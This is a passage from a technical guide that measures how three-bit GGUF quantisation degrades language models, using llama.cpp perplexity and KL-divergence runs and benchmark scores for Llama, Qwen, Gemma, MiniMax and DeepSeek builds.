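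`llama-imatrix` can merge matrices from several runs, so a publisher can combine prose, code and chats in different languages. Without the `--parse-special` option, the program reads the markers between speakers' turns in a chat as ordinary characters, and the statistics miss the marker tokens that appear in every real conversation.

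## Perplexity and KL divergence of three-bit files

Patodiya's broken Qwen builds had perplexities in the hundreds or higher, so a single measurement would have shown that they were broken. Most three-bit builds are damaged far less, so measuring the damage requires a closer comparison with the original model. llama.cpp's `llama-perplexity` program can report perplexity alone or compare a build's probabilities with the original's at every position in a text.

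### How the program scores a text

The basic command needs only a model and a text file:

```
./llama-perplexity -m llama-Q3_K_M.gguf -f wiki.test.raw
```

llama.cpp converts the text to tokens and cuts them into chunks as long as the context, 512 tokens by default. It processes each chunk starting from an empty cache. If the model uses a start-of-text token, that token replaces the first token of each chunk. llama.cpp scores only the second half of each chunk, so that the model always has some earlier text to predict from. With 512-token chunks, it scores the last 255 tokens, each of which has at least 257 tokens before it.

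The result comes with an error estimate. If σ is the standard deviation of the log-probabilities and *n* the number of scored tokens, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{PPL}\times\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

llama.cpp's manual *Perplexity* lists a perplexity of 6.233 ± 0.038 for the 16-bit Llama 3 8B on WikiText-2. The ± reflects the limited sample of text, because a different set of Wikipedia articles would give a somewhat different perplexity.

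This uncertainty estimate is too wide for comparing two builds on the same text, because a token that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Q4_K_M builds of Llama 3 8B had perplexities of 6.383 ± 0.039 with an importance matrix and 6.407 ± 0.039 without one, a difference smaller than the uncertainty. When the program compared each build with the original model token by token, the increase in perplexity was slightly smaller with the matrix (0.151 ± 0.004) than without it (0.175 ± 0.005).

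### Why scores from different studies don't compare

llama.cpp's figure for the 16-bit Llama 2 7B on WikiText-2 is 5.79. *Comparing Quantized Performance in Llama Models* reproduces a research paper's figure of 5.18 for the same model and dataset. The gap is about as large as the damage from quantising the model to Q2_K, which raises llama.cpp's figure by 0.63.

Context length is probably the main reason. Kawrakow's three-bit IQ3_S build of this model had a perplexity of 5.13 with 4,096-token chunks, lower than the unquantised model's with 512-token chunks. A model predicts better when it has more preceding text. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Rethinking Perplexity* using C4, a collection of web pages. The perplexity of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 10.17 with 1,024-token inputs to 8.16 with 8,192-token inputs.

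Perplexity also depends on how the software splits the text into chunks. In an example from Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the older model GPT-2 has a perplexity of 19.44 when the chunks don't overlap and 16.44 when each chunk overlaps half of the previous one.

Perplexity is averaged per token, so it can't be compared directly between models with different tokenizers. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each giving it a total probability of e⁻²⁰. If one splits the sentence into ten tokens and the other into eight, their perplexities are e², or 7.4, and e^2.5, or 12.2. Instruction tuning also tends to raise perplexity on ordinary text while making a model more useful.

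### KL divergence

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares the two models' whole lists of probabilities, whichever token actually came next. If the original gives token *i* the probability *Pᵢ* and the build gives it *Qᵢ*, the divergence at that position is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\,\ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Suppose there are only three possible tokens. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the three-bit build gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The three terms of the KL divergence are 0.236, −0.081 and −0.069, which add up to 0.085 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Identical probabilities would give zero. The original's probabilities weight the sum, so changes to tokens with high probability in the original count most.

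Measuring KL divergence takes two runs:

```
./llama-perplexity -m llama-f16.gguf -f wiki.test.raw --kl-divergence-base base.kld
./llama-perplexity -m llama-Q3_K_M.gguf --kl-divergence-base base.kld --kl-divergence
```

The first run saves the original model's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at every scored position, which takes 37 GiB for Llama 3. The second run compares the build's probabilities with the saved ones and averages the result. To save space, the program rounds the stored values to 16 bits, so even the original model differs from its own saved probabilities by 0.0006 nats. JohannesGaessler (2024), in *perplexity*, added this figure to the manual because it matters for 8-bit and 6-bit builds. It is negligible at three bits, where divergences are at least a hundred times larger.

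KL divergence equals the average rise in the logarithm of the perplexity when the text follows the original model's probabilities exactly. In the example, the first token would then come next 70% of the time, the second 20% and the third 10%, and the rise would average 0.085. The closer the original's probabilities match real text, the more nearly the two measures agree.

### The program's other statistics

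The same run also measures the change in the probability of the correct token, the one that came next in the text. In the example, if the first token is correct, the change is −20 percentage points. The program reports the mean of these changes, their root mean square (RMS, the typical size of a change in either direction) and their percentiles.

llama.cpp recommends checking whether the percentiles are symmetric. If large gains are as common as large losses, quantisation has mostly added noise, while a surplus of losses means that the model has become worse at predicting. For a Q4_K_M build of Llama 3 8B, the worst 1% of positions lost at least 20 points and the best 1% gained at least 12. For Q2_K, the figures were 87 and 26.

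Another statistic, "same top p", is the share of positions where the build and the original have the same most likely token. If that share is 90% and disagreements are independent, the chance of ten agreements in a row is about 35%. This is only a rough guide to conversations, because the program tests both models on a fixed text and doesn't measure how a reply develops after the build chooses a different token.

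Mean KL divergence can also overstate the change at a typical position. *Measuring model quantisation quality with KL divergence* (2026) tested a four-bit build of Qwen 3.6 27B in MLX, a format for Apple computers. The median divergence was only 0.022 nats, so most predictions hardly changed, but the mean was 0.113 because a small number changed greatly. The worst 1% of positions had divergences above 1.1.

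### Three-bit builds of Llama 3 8B

llama.cpp's manual has the most complete public comparison of the standard recipes on one model. The builds in this table used an importance matrix, except for Q8_0, and the last column gives the KL divergence of the same recipe without one:

| Build | Size (GiB) | Perplexity | KL divergence | Mean change in correct token's probability (points) | KL divergence without a matrix |
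|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 7.96 | 6.234 | – | −0.02 | 0.001 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.58 | 6.383 | 0.028 | −0.39 | 0.031 |
| Q3_K_L | 4.03 | 6.671 | 0.073 | −0.94 | 0.087 |
| Q3_K_M | 3.74 | 6.734 | 0.084 | −1.20 | 0.102 |
| IQ3_M | 3.53 | 6.898 | 0.103 | −3.18 | – |
| IQ3_S | 3.42 | 6.966 | 0.111 | −3.07 | – |
| IQ3_XS | 3.28 | 7.163 | 0.139 | −3.67 | – |
| IQ3_XXS | 3.05 | 7.458 | 0.184 | −3.92 | – |
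| Q3_K_S | 3.41 | 7.603 | 0.200 | −5.05 | 0.228 |

The original model has a perplexity of 6.232. Q4_K_M raises it by 2.4%, Q3_K_M by 8% and Q3_K_S by 22%. Going from Q4_K_M to Q3_K_M saves 0.84 GiB and triples the KL divergence. KL divergence varies almost as much within the three-bit group, where Q3_K_S has 2.7 times the divergence of Q3_K_L.

Q3_K_S is a poor choice here. IQ3_S is almost the same size and has just over half the divergence, and even IQ3_XXS, which is 0.36 GiB smaller, does better. In Kawrakow's older tests on Llama 2 70B, Q3_K_S did better than IQ3_XXS. In both sets of tests, the importance matrices came from the same dataset as the test text, which probably makes every build here except Q8_0 look better than it is.

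An importance matrix lowered the divergence of the Q3_K builds by 12% to 17%, so Q3_K_M with a matrix had slightly lower divergence than Q3_K_L without one. The amount of sample text used to compute the matrix hardly mattered. For Q2_K, the divergence was 0.337 with a matrix from 1,000 tokens, 0.332 with one from 10 million, and 0.445 without a matrix.

The IQ3 builds lose more of the correct token's probability than expected from their KL divergence. IQ3_M and a Q3_K_M build made without an importance matrix have almost the same perplexity and divergence, but the mean loss is 3.2 percentage points for IQ3_M and 2.0 for Q3_K_M. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 is a loss of ten percentage points but changes the logarithm of the probability very little, so the IQ3 builds may be losing confidence mainly where the original model was nearly certain and right.

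### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Much of the advice about three-bit files dates from Llama 2, which tolerated quantisation better. llama.cpp's manual compares the two generations without importance matrices:

| Build | Perplexity increase, Llama 2 7B | Perplexity increase, Llama 3 8B | KL divergence, Llama 2 7B | KL divergence, Llama 3 8B | Same top token, Llama 2 7B | Same top token, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
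| Q6_K | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.002 | 0.005 | 97.5% | 96.0% |
| Q4_K_M | 1.4% | 2.8% | 0.013 | 0.031 | 94.7% | 91.9% |
| Q2_K | 10.8% | 56.5% | 0.109 | 0.445 | 85.6% | 71.1% |

(The manual lists a perplexity of 5.79 for the Q2_K build of Llama 2, but that is the original's score. The increase it reports implies 6.42.)

This comparison has no three-bit build, but the Llama 3 table includes one. Without an importance matrix, Llama 3 8B has a divergence of 0.102 at Q3_K_M, about the same as Llama 2 7B at Q2_K. It needs Q5_K_M, at 0.011, to match Llama 2 at Q4_K_M.

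Kawrakow, who posts as ikawrakow, found a similar shift in the 70B models. Llama 3.1 70B needed about one more bit per weight than Llama 2 70B for the same percentage increase in perplexity. By that measure, a 3.5-bit build of the newer model is about as damaged as a 2.5-bit build of the older one. Even Q6_K, which used to raise perplexity by only 0.10% to 0.15%, raised it by 0.65% in Llama 3.1 70B. He thinks the newer weights hold more information because Meta trained the model on more text.

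### When perplexity stays level

Kawrakow used perplexity for these tests because it is more convenient to calculate than KL divergence and the two are closely related. In the Llama 3 8B table, the logarithm of the perplexity ratio is close to the KL divergence, at 0.078 against 0.084 for Q3_K_M and 0.199 against 0.200 for Q3_K_S. That model hasn't had instruction tuning, so its probabilities fit ordinary text fairly well.

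Perplexity and KL divergence can disagree in other models. In the three-token example, suppose the first token is correct at one position and the second token at another. The build lowers the first token's probability from 0.7 to 0.5 and raises the second's from 0.2 to 0.3. Perplexity improves from 2.67 to 2.58, even though the KL divergence is 0.085 at both positions.

Something like this happened in huy-rocks.vercel.app's *Qwen3.6 27B quantization benchmark* (2026), a test of 33 builds on WikiText-2 with 8,192-token chunks and an 8-bit cache. These are some of the results:

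| Build | Publisher | Perplexity | KL divergence | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | Unsloth | 6.57 | 0.020 | 97.8% |
| Q4_K_M | Unsloth | 6.67 | 0.070 | 94.2% |
| UD-Q3_K_XL | Unsloth | 6.62 | 0.105 | 91.8% |
| Q3_K_M | Unsloth | 6.45 | 0.129 | 90.4% |
| Q3_K_M | mradermacher | 6.48 | 0.140 | 89.9% |
| IQ3_M | mradermacher | 7.45 | 0.181 | 88.6% |
| Q3_K_S | mradermacher | 6.91 | 0.181 | 87.4% |

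Three Q3_K builds have the lowest perplexity of all 33, ahead of Q8_0, with Unsloth's Q3_K_M first. Yet that build's KL divergence is six times that of Q8_0, and its most likely token differs from the original model's at about one position in ten, compared with one in 45 for Q8_0. The rounding has probably shifted the model's probabilities in a direction that happens to suit Wikipedia articles, so the low perplexity is little evidence that the build is a faithful copy.

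These results also weaken the case for IQ3. IQ3_M had about half the divergence of Q3_K_S on Llama 3 8B but about the same divergence on Qwen 3.6 27B, and nobody has explained why the two models differ.

### Gemma 4 31B on realistic text

Wikipedia articles are a narrow test for a chat model. localbench's 2026 *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark* compared 53 builds from four uploaders with the 16-bit original, using about 250,000 tokens in six categories: coding, general chat, tool calling, science, non-Latin scripts and long documents.

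Builds of about the same size gave different results depending on the uploader, except at Q8_0, where all four uploaders' files gave identical results. At every other size, the build with the lowest divergence came from Unsloth or bartowski, and neither was consistently ahead. Eight of Unsloth's nine "UD" builds were the best at their size. The exception was the three-bit UD-IQ3_XXS, which was worse than a build of the same size labelled UD-Q2_K_XL. The Qwen test suggests that the uploader matters less than the recipe. Unsloth's and mradermacher's Q3_K_M builds differed by 9% in divergence, while mradermacher's Q3_K_S had a divergence 29% higher than their Q3_K_M.

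Results for long documents and non-Latin scripts degraded most at every bit width. Even at Q8_0, the KL divergence was 0.466 for long documents and 0.222 for non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.078 for tool calling and 0.069 for science. The figure for long documents is hard to believe for an 8-bit file, because it is twice that of the worst three-bit build in the Llama 3 8B table.

localbench's *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, which describes the method, attributes its high figures to harder text. Most published tests use Wikipedia in chunks of about 2,048 tokens, while these prompts run to about 30,000 tokens and include the chat template. Text certainly makes a difference. In the MLX tests, an 8-bit build of Qwen 3.6 27B had a divergence of 0.0016 on short prompts and 0.0139 on Wikipedia chunks.

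localbench's method is also approximate, since it compares only the 40 most likely tokens from each model and assigns a low stand-in probability to any token missing from one of the lists. This approximation probably isn't the main cause, because a similar shortcut with 64 tokens changed the result by less than 7% in the MLX tests.

Gemma itself seems to be a large part of the explanation. localbench's *Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with q8_0 and q4_0 KV cache* left the weights at 16 bits and quantised only the key-value cache, to eight bits. On the same text, the divergence was 0.108 for Gemma 4 31B, 0.377 for Gemma's mixture-of-experts version, 26B-A4B, and 0.024 for Qwen 3.6 27B.

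An even smaller change can have a large effect on that version. In *Very bad results with model quant and KV cache quant*, a user switched the KV cache from one 16-bit format (BF16) to another (F16) and left the weights unchanged. The mean KL divergence was 0.49, and the most likely token stayed the same at only 82% of positions. Another user saw no such effect on a much smaller Gemma model but found very large divergences on 26B-A4B with an 8-bit cache.

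The first user's test used raw Wikipedia text, on which 26B-A4B had a perplexity of about 18,000 with either cache format. When a model predicts a text this badly, its predictions may be so unstable that rounding easily changes them. localbench reduces this problem by using the chat template, but it still scores every token of the prompt, including the user's messages, which a chat model never has to write. Some of the measured divergence may therefore have little effect on replies. A three-bit Gemma build is best compared with Gemma's Q8_0 result on the same text, because even the 8-bit file would fail a threshold taken from Llama or Qwen.

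The losses on long documents may still be partly real. *gemma-4-31b-it*, the model card for one person's four-bit conversion, reports that the model became worse at finding information far back in a text when the layers that attend to the whole text were quantised, and that retrieval was exact when those layers were kept at 16 bits. This is a single informal report about a four-bit model, but it concerns the model's answers, which KL divergence on a prompt doesn't measure.

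## Knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following scores

Most users care more about how many extra wrong answers a build gives than about its KL divergence. In his January 2026 study, Kurt ran five benchmarks on the 16-bit Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on 13 builds of it, from Q3_K_S to Q8_0. He made every build without an importance matrix, so a three-bit file from a publisher that uses one would probably score somewhat higher.

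### Five benchmarks on one 8B model

- GSM8K has 1,319 school-level word problems. The model sees five worked examples, then writes out its own solution.
- MMLU has about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics.
- IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas.
- HellaSwag has about 10,000 descriptions of everyday situations, and the model has to pick the most plausible of four endings.
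- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Kurt used the version that measures how much of its probability the model gives to true answers.

| Benchmark | F16 | Q3_K_S | Q3_K_M | Q3_K_L | Q4_K_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.63 | 68.31 | 73.16 | 74.07 | 77.33 |
| MMLU | 63.50 | 59.31 | 62.01 | 62.31 | 62.06 |
| IFEval | 78.93 | 73.89 | 77.19 | 79.14 | 80.26 |
| HellaSwag | 72.51 | 71.87 | 73.41 | 73.54 | 72.79 |
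| TruthfulQA | 54.79 | 54.08 | 54.56 | 54.84 | 53.40 |
| Average | 69.47 | 65.49 | 68.07 | 68.78 | 69.17 |
| Perplexity | 7.32 | 8.96 | 7.96 | 7.81 | 7.62 |

Q3_K_S solved 901 of the GSM8K problems, compared with 1,024 for the original model. Q3_K_L, which is about 0.6 GiB larger, recovered more than half of that loss, and its average score was within 0.7 points of the original's. It also averaged higher than Q4_0 (67.98), an older four-bit type with a larger file, though that difference could be due to chance.

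### Which differences are real

Another set of questions of the same kind would give somewhat different scores. Kurt reports a standard error for most scores, about 1.2 points on GSM8K and 0.4 on MMLU. If two scores have standard errors *a* and *b* and are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(*a*² + *b*²). Dividing each build's change from the original by that figure gives:

| Benchmark | Q3_K_S | Q3_K_M | Q3_K_L | Q4_K_S |
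|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −5.4 | −2.7 | −2.1 | −0.2 |
| MMLU | −7.7 | −2.7 | −2.2 | −2.6 |
| IFEval (whole prompts, strict) | −2.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| HellaSwag | −1.0 | +1.4 | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.6 |

Chance alone produces a value beyond ±2 about one time in 20. With 13 builds and five benchmarks, that should happen about three times even if quantisation had no effect. The Q3_K_S losses on GSM8K and MMLU are far too large to be chance. Its loss on IFEval is probably real too, but the evidence is much weaker.

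The values between −2 and −3 are less certain individually. However, all seven builds below five bits scored lower than the original on both GSM8K and MMLU, so I expect most of them got slightly worse. Q4_K_S scored no higher on MMLU than Q3_K_M or Q3_K_L, despite its extra bits.

Q5_0 had the highest average, 69.92, which is 0.45 points above the original. That difference is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.8 points assuming a standard error of 1.8 for each IFEval score. Kurt also warns against reading the higher average as an improvement.

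A paired test, which compares two models question by question as llama.cpp does token by token for perplexity, would settle more of these cases. Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, add nothing to the difference. Suppose the original alone solves *b* problems and the build alone solves *c*, out of *N*. The standard error of the difference is then approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/N\,}}{N}$$

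Q3_K_L solved 47 fewer GSM8K problems than the original. Kurt reports only totals, so we don't know how many problems only the original solved (*b*) or how many only Q3_K_L solved (*c*). If *b* were 97 and *c* were 50, the standard error would be 0.9 points, and the drop in score would be nearly four times that. If they were 174 and 127, the standard error would be 1.3 points. The unpaired calculation gives 1.7 points. Even when two models have equal totals, many of their individual answers can differ.

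### Subjects and answer formats

The MMLU loss at Q3_K_S varied by subject group. Humanities fell from 59.2 to 52.7 and social sciences from 74.6 to 70.1, while science and mathematics fell only from 50.7 to 50.4. About half of the humanities questions come from two subjects, professional law and a set of moral scenarios with an unusual answer format, so a problem with one of them could account for much of the humanities drop. Kurt doesn't break the groups down further, so these scores don't establish that three-bit rounding spares scientific knowledge.

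GSM8K scores depend heavily on answer format. The scores above use a lenient rule that accepts the final number anywhere in the reply. Under a strict rule, which also requires the expected answer layout, the original model scores only 24.6. Q3_K_S scores 22.1, Q3_K_M 9.9, Q3_K_L 10.5 and Q5_0 37.7.

These differences are much larger than the standard errors. Quantisation has changed how often the model copies the layout of the worked examples, and the direction of the change doesn't follow bit width. Someone who used only the strict rule would wrongly conclude that Q3_K_M had lost 60% of the model's arithmetic ability and that Q5_0 had improved it by half. But a change in layout can matter as much as a wrong answer to a user whose program has to read the model's replies.

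### One choice or many steps

In the multiple-choice tests, the testing program picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without having the model write an answer. If the original model gives the right option 60% and the next one 20%, a quantised build that gives them 45% and 30% still gets the question right. Quantisation changes the answer only when the top options have similar probabilities, and some of those changes are from wrong to right. HellaSwag scores are especially insensitive to quantisation because each ending is several words long, so errors on individual tokens partly cancel.

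A GSM8K solution is a chain of steps, and an early mistake usually spoils the later ones. If a solution has *n* steps that must all be right, and each is right with probability *p*, the chance of a correct answer is

$$p^{\,n}$$

If a solution takes ten steps and every step must be correct, the original model's score of 77.6% corresponds to 97.5% accuracy per step, and the Q3_K_S score of 68.3% to 96.3%. A loss of 1.2 points of accuracy per step is therefore enough to lower the score by nine points. In real solutions, some steps are harder than others and a model can correct its own mistakes, but small losses per step still add up to a larger drop in the score.

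Compounding doesn't explain all the results in the table. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so the original model scored 38.5 points above chance, and Q3_K_S lost 11% of that margin. On GSM8K, where guessing scores almost nothing, it lost 12%. By this measure, the loss on knowledge questions was nearly as large as the loss on arithmetic, although each MMLU question needs only one choice. On HellaSwag, Q3_K_S lost about 1% of the margin. Q4_K_S lost more on MMLU than on GSM8K, the reverse of the usual order, with losses of 4% and less than 0.5% of the margin.

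### Qwen3.5, up to 397 billion weights

Tests of larger models in 2026 mostly match Kurt's finding that three-bit builds vary widely and that the better ones stay close to the original. They give less support to his finding that arithmetic suffers most.

*Summary of Qwen3.5 GGUF Evaluations + My Evaluation Method* (Marie, 2026) describes tests of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models with 9, 27, 35 and 397 billion weights. Marie used llama.cpp to run each build on 750 to 998 prompts from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming) and Math500 (mathematics problems). The models could write up to 32,000 tokens per answer. He combined the benchmarks because each sample was too small to report separately.

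Marie reports the relative increase in errors. If the original gets 10 questions in 100 wrong and the build gets 15 wrong, errors have risen by 50%. He treats changes of up to about 10% as noise.

For the 397B model, Unsloth's *Qwen3.5* guide gives his results on 750 prompts. The original scored 81.3%, Unsloth's UD-Q4_K_XL build 80.5% and its UD-Q3_K_XL build 80.7%. The three-bit build got about five more questions wrong than the original, a 3.5% increase in errors, while memory needs fell from 810 GB to about 180 GB. With 750 prompts, the unpaired standard error of the difference is 2 points, so the test rules out a large drop in accuracy but not a loss of two or three points.

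The larger model's 3.5% increase in errors is similar to the 8B model's 3.3% increase with Q3_K_L on Kurt's MMLU scores. The benchmarks differ, so these figures aren't enough to rank the two models, but the three-bit results alone don't show that the larger model withstands quantisation better.

Results at lower bit widths are better evidence. *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations*, an earlier post in Marie's newsletter, The Kaitchup, reports that a two-bit build of the 397B model scored within the margin of error of the original. A build whose weights are mostly −1, 0 or +1 times a scale made only 18% more errors. Smaller models degrade far more at such low bit widths.

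Marie is more cautious about the 9B, 27B and 35B models. He advises against two-bit builds, calls four-bit ones very safe, and says that Q3 "is not always good enough". By his standard, this presumably means that some three-bit builds raised errors by more than 10%. Publishers have since replaced several of the files he tested, and he expects the new ones to do at least as well.

He also found that Math500 scores stayed roughly level even at two bits, while scores fell on MMLU-Pro and the harder reasoning tasks. This is nearly the reverse of the order at 8B, probably because of how difficult each test was for the models taking it. Recent models get almost all of Math500 right, so they can lose some accuracy at each step and still reach the answer, whereas the 8B Llama model failed more than a fifth of GSM8K even before quantisation.

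### MiniMax M2.5

Very large models don't always tolerate quantisation well. The Kaitchup ran the same tests on MiniMax M2.5, another very large model, with builds from several publishers. Even some four-bit builds scored far below the original, although the publishers had used broadly the same methods that worked so well on Qwen3.5 397B. Qwen's good three-bit results therefore didn't hold for MiniMax.

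The same post describes Llama 3.1 8B as well known for degrading noticeably at four bits. Kurt's results only slightly support this, since his Q4_K_S and Q4_K_M builds each lost about 0.3 points on average, mostly on MMLU.

### Newer 27B models

Migdał, in *Do Qwen3.6 27B quantizations break the pelican?*, tested most of Unsloth's builds of Qwen3.6 27B on 120 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. The original model solved 70.8%, Q3_K_M 73.3% and Q3_K_S 54.2%. Q3_K_S is only 1.2 GB smaller than Q3_K_M but solved 23 fewer problems. This gap between the small and medium recipes was much wider than at 8B, but the problems were harder and the model produced long chains of reasoning.

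He also had each build draw a pelican riding a bicycle five times, then had another model compare the drawings in pairs with their sources hidden. Builds with four or more bits were indistinguishable from the original, two-bit builds lost, and three-bit builds were borderline.

For the next model, Qwen3.8 27B, a summary on the bookmarking site scuttle.klotz.me gives Marie's results on 950 prompts from MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond. Accuracy here is a percentage of the original's score:

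| Build | Publisher | Size (GB) | Accuracy relative to original | Tokens written (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UD-Q4_K_XL | Unsloth | 17.2 | 101.0% | 9.5 |
| IQ3_S | AtomicChat | 13.6 | 101.1% | 10.5 |
| UD-Q3_K_XL | Unsloth | 12.8 | 100.0% | 9.9 |
| IQ3_XXS | bartowski | 12.4 | 97.7% | 11.5 |
| UD-IQ3_XXS | Unsloth | 10.6 | 95.5% | 12.3 |
| IQ3_XXS | ISTA-DASLab | 10.1 | 96.5% | 10.9 |
| UD-Q2_K_XL | Unsloth | 9.5 | 96.0% | 11.9 |
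| UD-IQ2_XXS | Unsloth | 7.3 | 74.3% | 12.0 |

Three-bit builds of around 13 GB (3.7 to 4 bits per weight) show no measurable loss, while those near 10 GB lose about 4%. If the original model gets roughly 80% right, the standard error of each comparison is a little over 2%, so the ranking within the 10 GB group is unreliable. The larger drop comes between 9.5 and 7.3 GB.

The last column shows output length, which accuracy scores don't measure. Unsloth's UD-IQ3_XXS build wrote 30% more tokens than its four-bit build to answer the same questions, which could cancel much of the speed gained from a smaller file.

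The research group ISTA-DASLab chose the bits for its build with its own methods, which its model card, *Qwen3.8-27B · GSQ-RCO GGUFs*, calls GSQ and RCO. Interfaze's copy of the card, *Qwen3.8 27B GSQ RCO GGUF*, reports that the model at 3.00 bits per weight already matches the original on the 2025 AIME problems. Because there are only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, a match is compatible with the small loss in Marie's broader test.

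Instruction following seems to hold up well at three bits. In *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, Migdał found no change on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from the original down to UD-Q2_K_XL. GPQA Diamond scores were level down to Q4_K_M and slightly lower at two bits. He tested no three-bit build, but its IFBench score would drop only if it did worse than the smaller two-bit build. Three-bit builds occasionally do worse than two-bit ones, as with Patodiya's Qwen2.5-Coder-3B.

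### Do perplexity and KL divergence predict the scores?

Across Kurt's 13 builds, they line up well. The correlation between perplexity and average score is −0.96, or −0.81 without the extreme case of Q3_K_S. Kurt nevertheless argues that perplexity is an incomplete guide, and his main evidence is three five-bit builds with identical perplexity:

| Build | Perplexity | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU | GSM8K, strict format |
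|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q5_0 | 7.43 | 79.08 | 80.14 | 63.18 | 37.68 |
| Q5_1 | 7.43 | 78.47 | 79.79 | 63.68 | 20.62 |
| Q5_K_S | 7.43 | 75.66 | 79.50 | 63.36 | 17.13 |

The task scores don't support him as strongly as he suggests. The IFEval scores differ by less than a point. The largest GSM8K gap is 3.4 points, or 2.1 standard errors, and chance could easily produce a gap that size among three pairs. The strict-format scores support him much better. Q5_0 used the expected layout nearly twice as often as Q5_1, a difference of about ten standard errors that didn't show up in perplexity.

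How much a rise in perplexity matters also depends on the model. Marie complains that people take claims like "+0.5 PPL is big" at face value. In Kurt's table, Q3_K_L raised perplexity by 0.49 and lowered the average score by 0.7 points.

KL divergence and perplexity are least reliable as guides to task scores when the builds come from different publishers. Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* (2026) compares two builds of MiniMax M2.5 that Marie tested. Unsloth's IQ2_XXS build beat an IQ3_S build by the publisher AesSedai on LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro, despite being 11 GB smaller, but it had worse KL divergence (0.355 against 0.244) and perplexity (9.03 against 8.28). (Unsloth's page swaps the two labels, since perplexity can't be below 1.) Unsloth attributes the mismatch to the overlap between Wikipedia tests and the Wikipedia-like sample text used to make many importance matrices. The company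 has an interest in this argument because its own build had the worse figures, but the task results come from Marie.

KL divergence predicted scores better when all the builds came from one publisher and one model. Migdał found that the builds of Qwen3.6 27B with a divergence below 0.05 solved about as many AIME problems as the original, while all those above 0.08 solved fewer. Divergence separated the good three-bit builds from the bad ones more reliably than file size did.

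Those thresholds apply only to Migdał's measurements. Since Q3_K_M kept its score, its divergence in his test can't have been above 0.08. The huy-rocks.vercel.app benchmark, which used longer chunks of text and an 8-bit cache, measured 0.129 for Unsloth's Q3_K_M build of the same model. Applying Migdał's cut-off to that figure would have ruled out a build that solved three more problems than the original.

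## Long reasoning, code, long documents and languages other than English

Small losses of accuracy per step matter more as solutions get longer. A reasoning model, which developers train to work at length before answering, may write thousands of tokens on a competition problem. If each step independently survives with probability 0.999, a 1,000-step chain survives with probability

$$0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

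If quantisation doubled the error rate to 0.002 per step, the chain would survive only 14% of the time.

Real models do better than this because they can go back and correct mistakes. A model that corrects nine in ten of its errors completes the first chain correctly 90% of the time. Errors also aren't independent. They tend to cluster at steps where the model's predictions were already uncertain, so many solutions contain no risky step. But quantisation might also weaken error correction. If the error rate doubles and the model corrects only eight errors in ten, its chance of completing the chain correctly drops from 90% to 67%.

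### Reasoning models at three bits

The most direct GGUF evidence comes from China Unicom, where Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization*, tested llama.cpp builds of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights. Their baseline was DeepSeek's own online service, which runs the model at eight bits. They also tested a 32B Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's written solutions, using a 16-bit baseline. To reduce noise, they averaged eight answers per AIME problem and four per question on the other tests shown here:

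| Test | R1, 8-bit | R1, Q4_K_M | R1, Q3_K_M | R1, DQ3_K_M | 32B, 16-bit | 32B, Q3_K_M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.53 | 75.43 | 72.50 | 75.41 | 69.59 | 71.24 |
| MATH-500 | 95.45 | 95.55 | 94.15 | 95.35 | 93.65 | 93.50 |
| GPQA | 69.58 | 69.95 | 65.80 | 68.95 | 61.85 | 60.20 |
| LiveCodeBench | 64.16 | 62.41 | 61.95 | 63.15 | 57.08 | 55.20 |
| MBPP (simple Python) | 92.60 | 91.60 | 90.43 | 92.80 | 89.35 | 88.93 |

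R1 got worse at Q3_K_M (3.81 bits per weight) but didn't collapse. If the ranges printed with the scores are standard deviations between runs, the GPQA loss is 2.7 times its standard error and the AIME loss is 2.1 times. Wrong answers rose by 22% on AIME and 29% on MATH-500, compared with 12% on both GPQA and MMLU. The larger increases on the two maths tests are consistent with errors accumulating during long reasoning, though AIME has only 30 problems. The 32B model barely changed.

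DQ3_K_M is the group's own recipe. It uses Q6_K for the experts' `ffn_down` tensors in the first two layers, Q4_K in every fourth layer after that and Q3_K in the rest. It averages 3.59 bits per weight, less than Q3_K_M, yet R1 scored higher with it on all nine tests in the study. Much of the loss with Q3_K_M therefore seems to come from how that recipe distributes bits across tensors.

Three-bit results outside GGUF can look far worse. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested AWQ and GPTQ on reasoning models in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* and called four-bit weights nearly lossless but three-bit weights risky. A 1.5B model trained on R1's solutions lost an average of 1.4 points across five tests with four-bit AWQ, 10.7 with three-bit GPTQ and 16.6 with three-bit AWQ. Going from four-bit to three-bit AWQ cut its AIME score from 23.3% to 3.3% and its GSM8K score from 83.5% to 65.8%.

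These results are compatible with the DeepSeek ones because the tests differed in both model size and quantisation method. Liu and colleagues used a model about a twentieth the size of the 32B one and gave each group of 128 weights a single scale and offset, whereas Q3_K has a scale for every 16 weights. Their three-bit format would take roughly 3.2 bits per weight, well below what Q3_K_M uses.

### Where the mistakes come in

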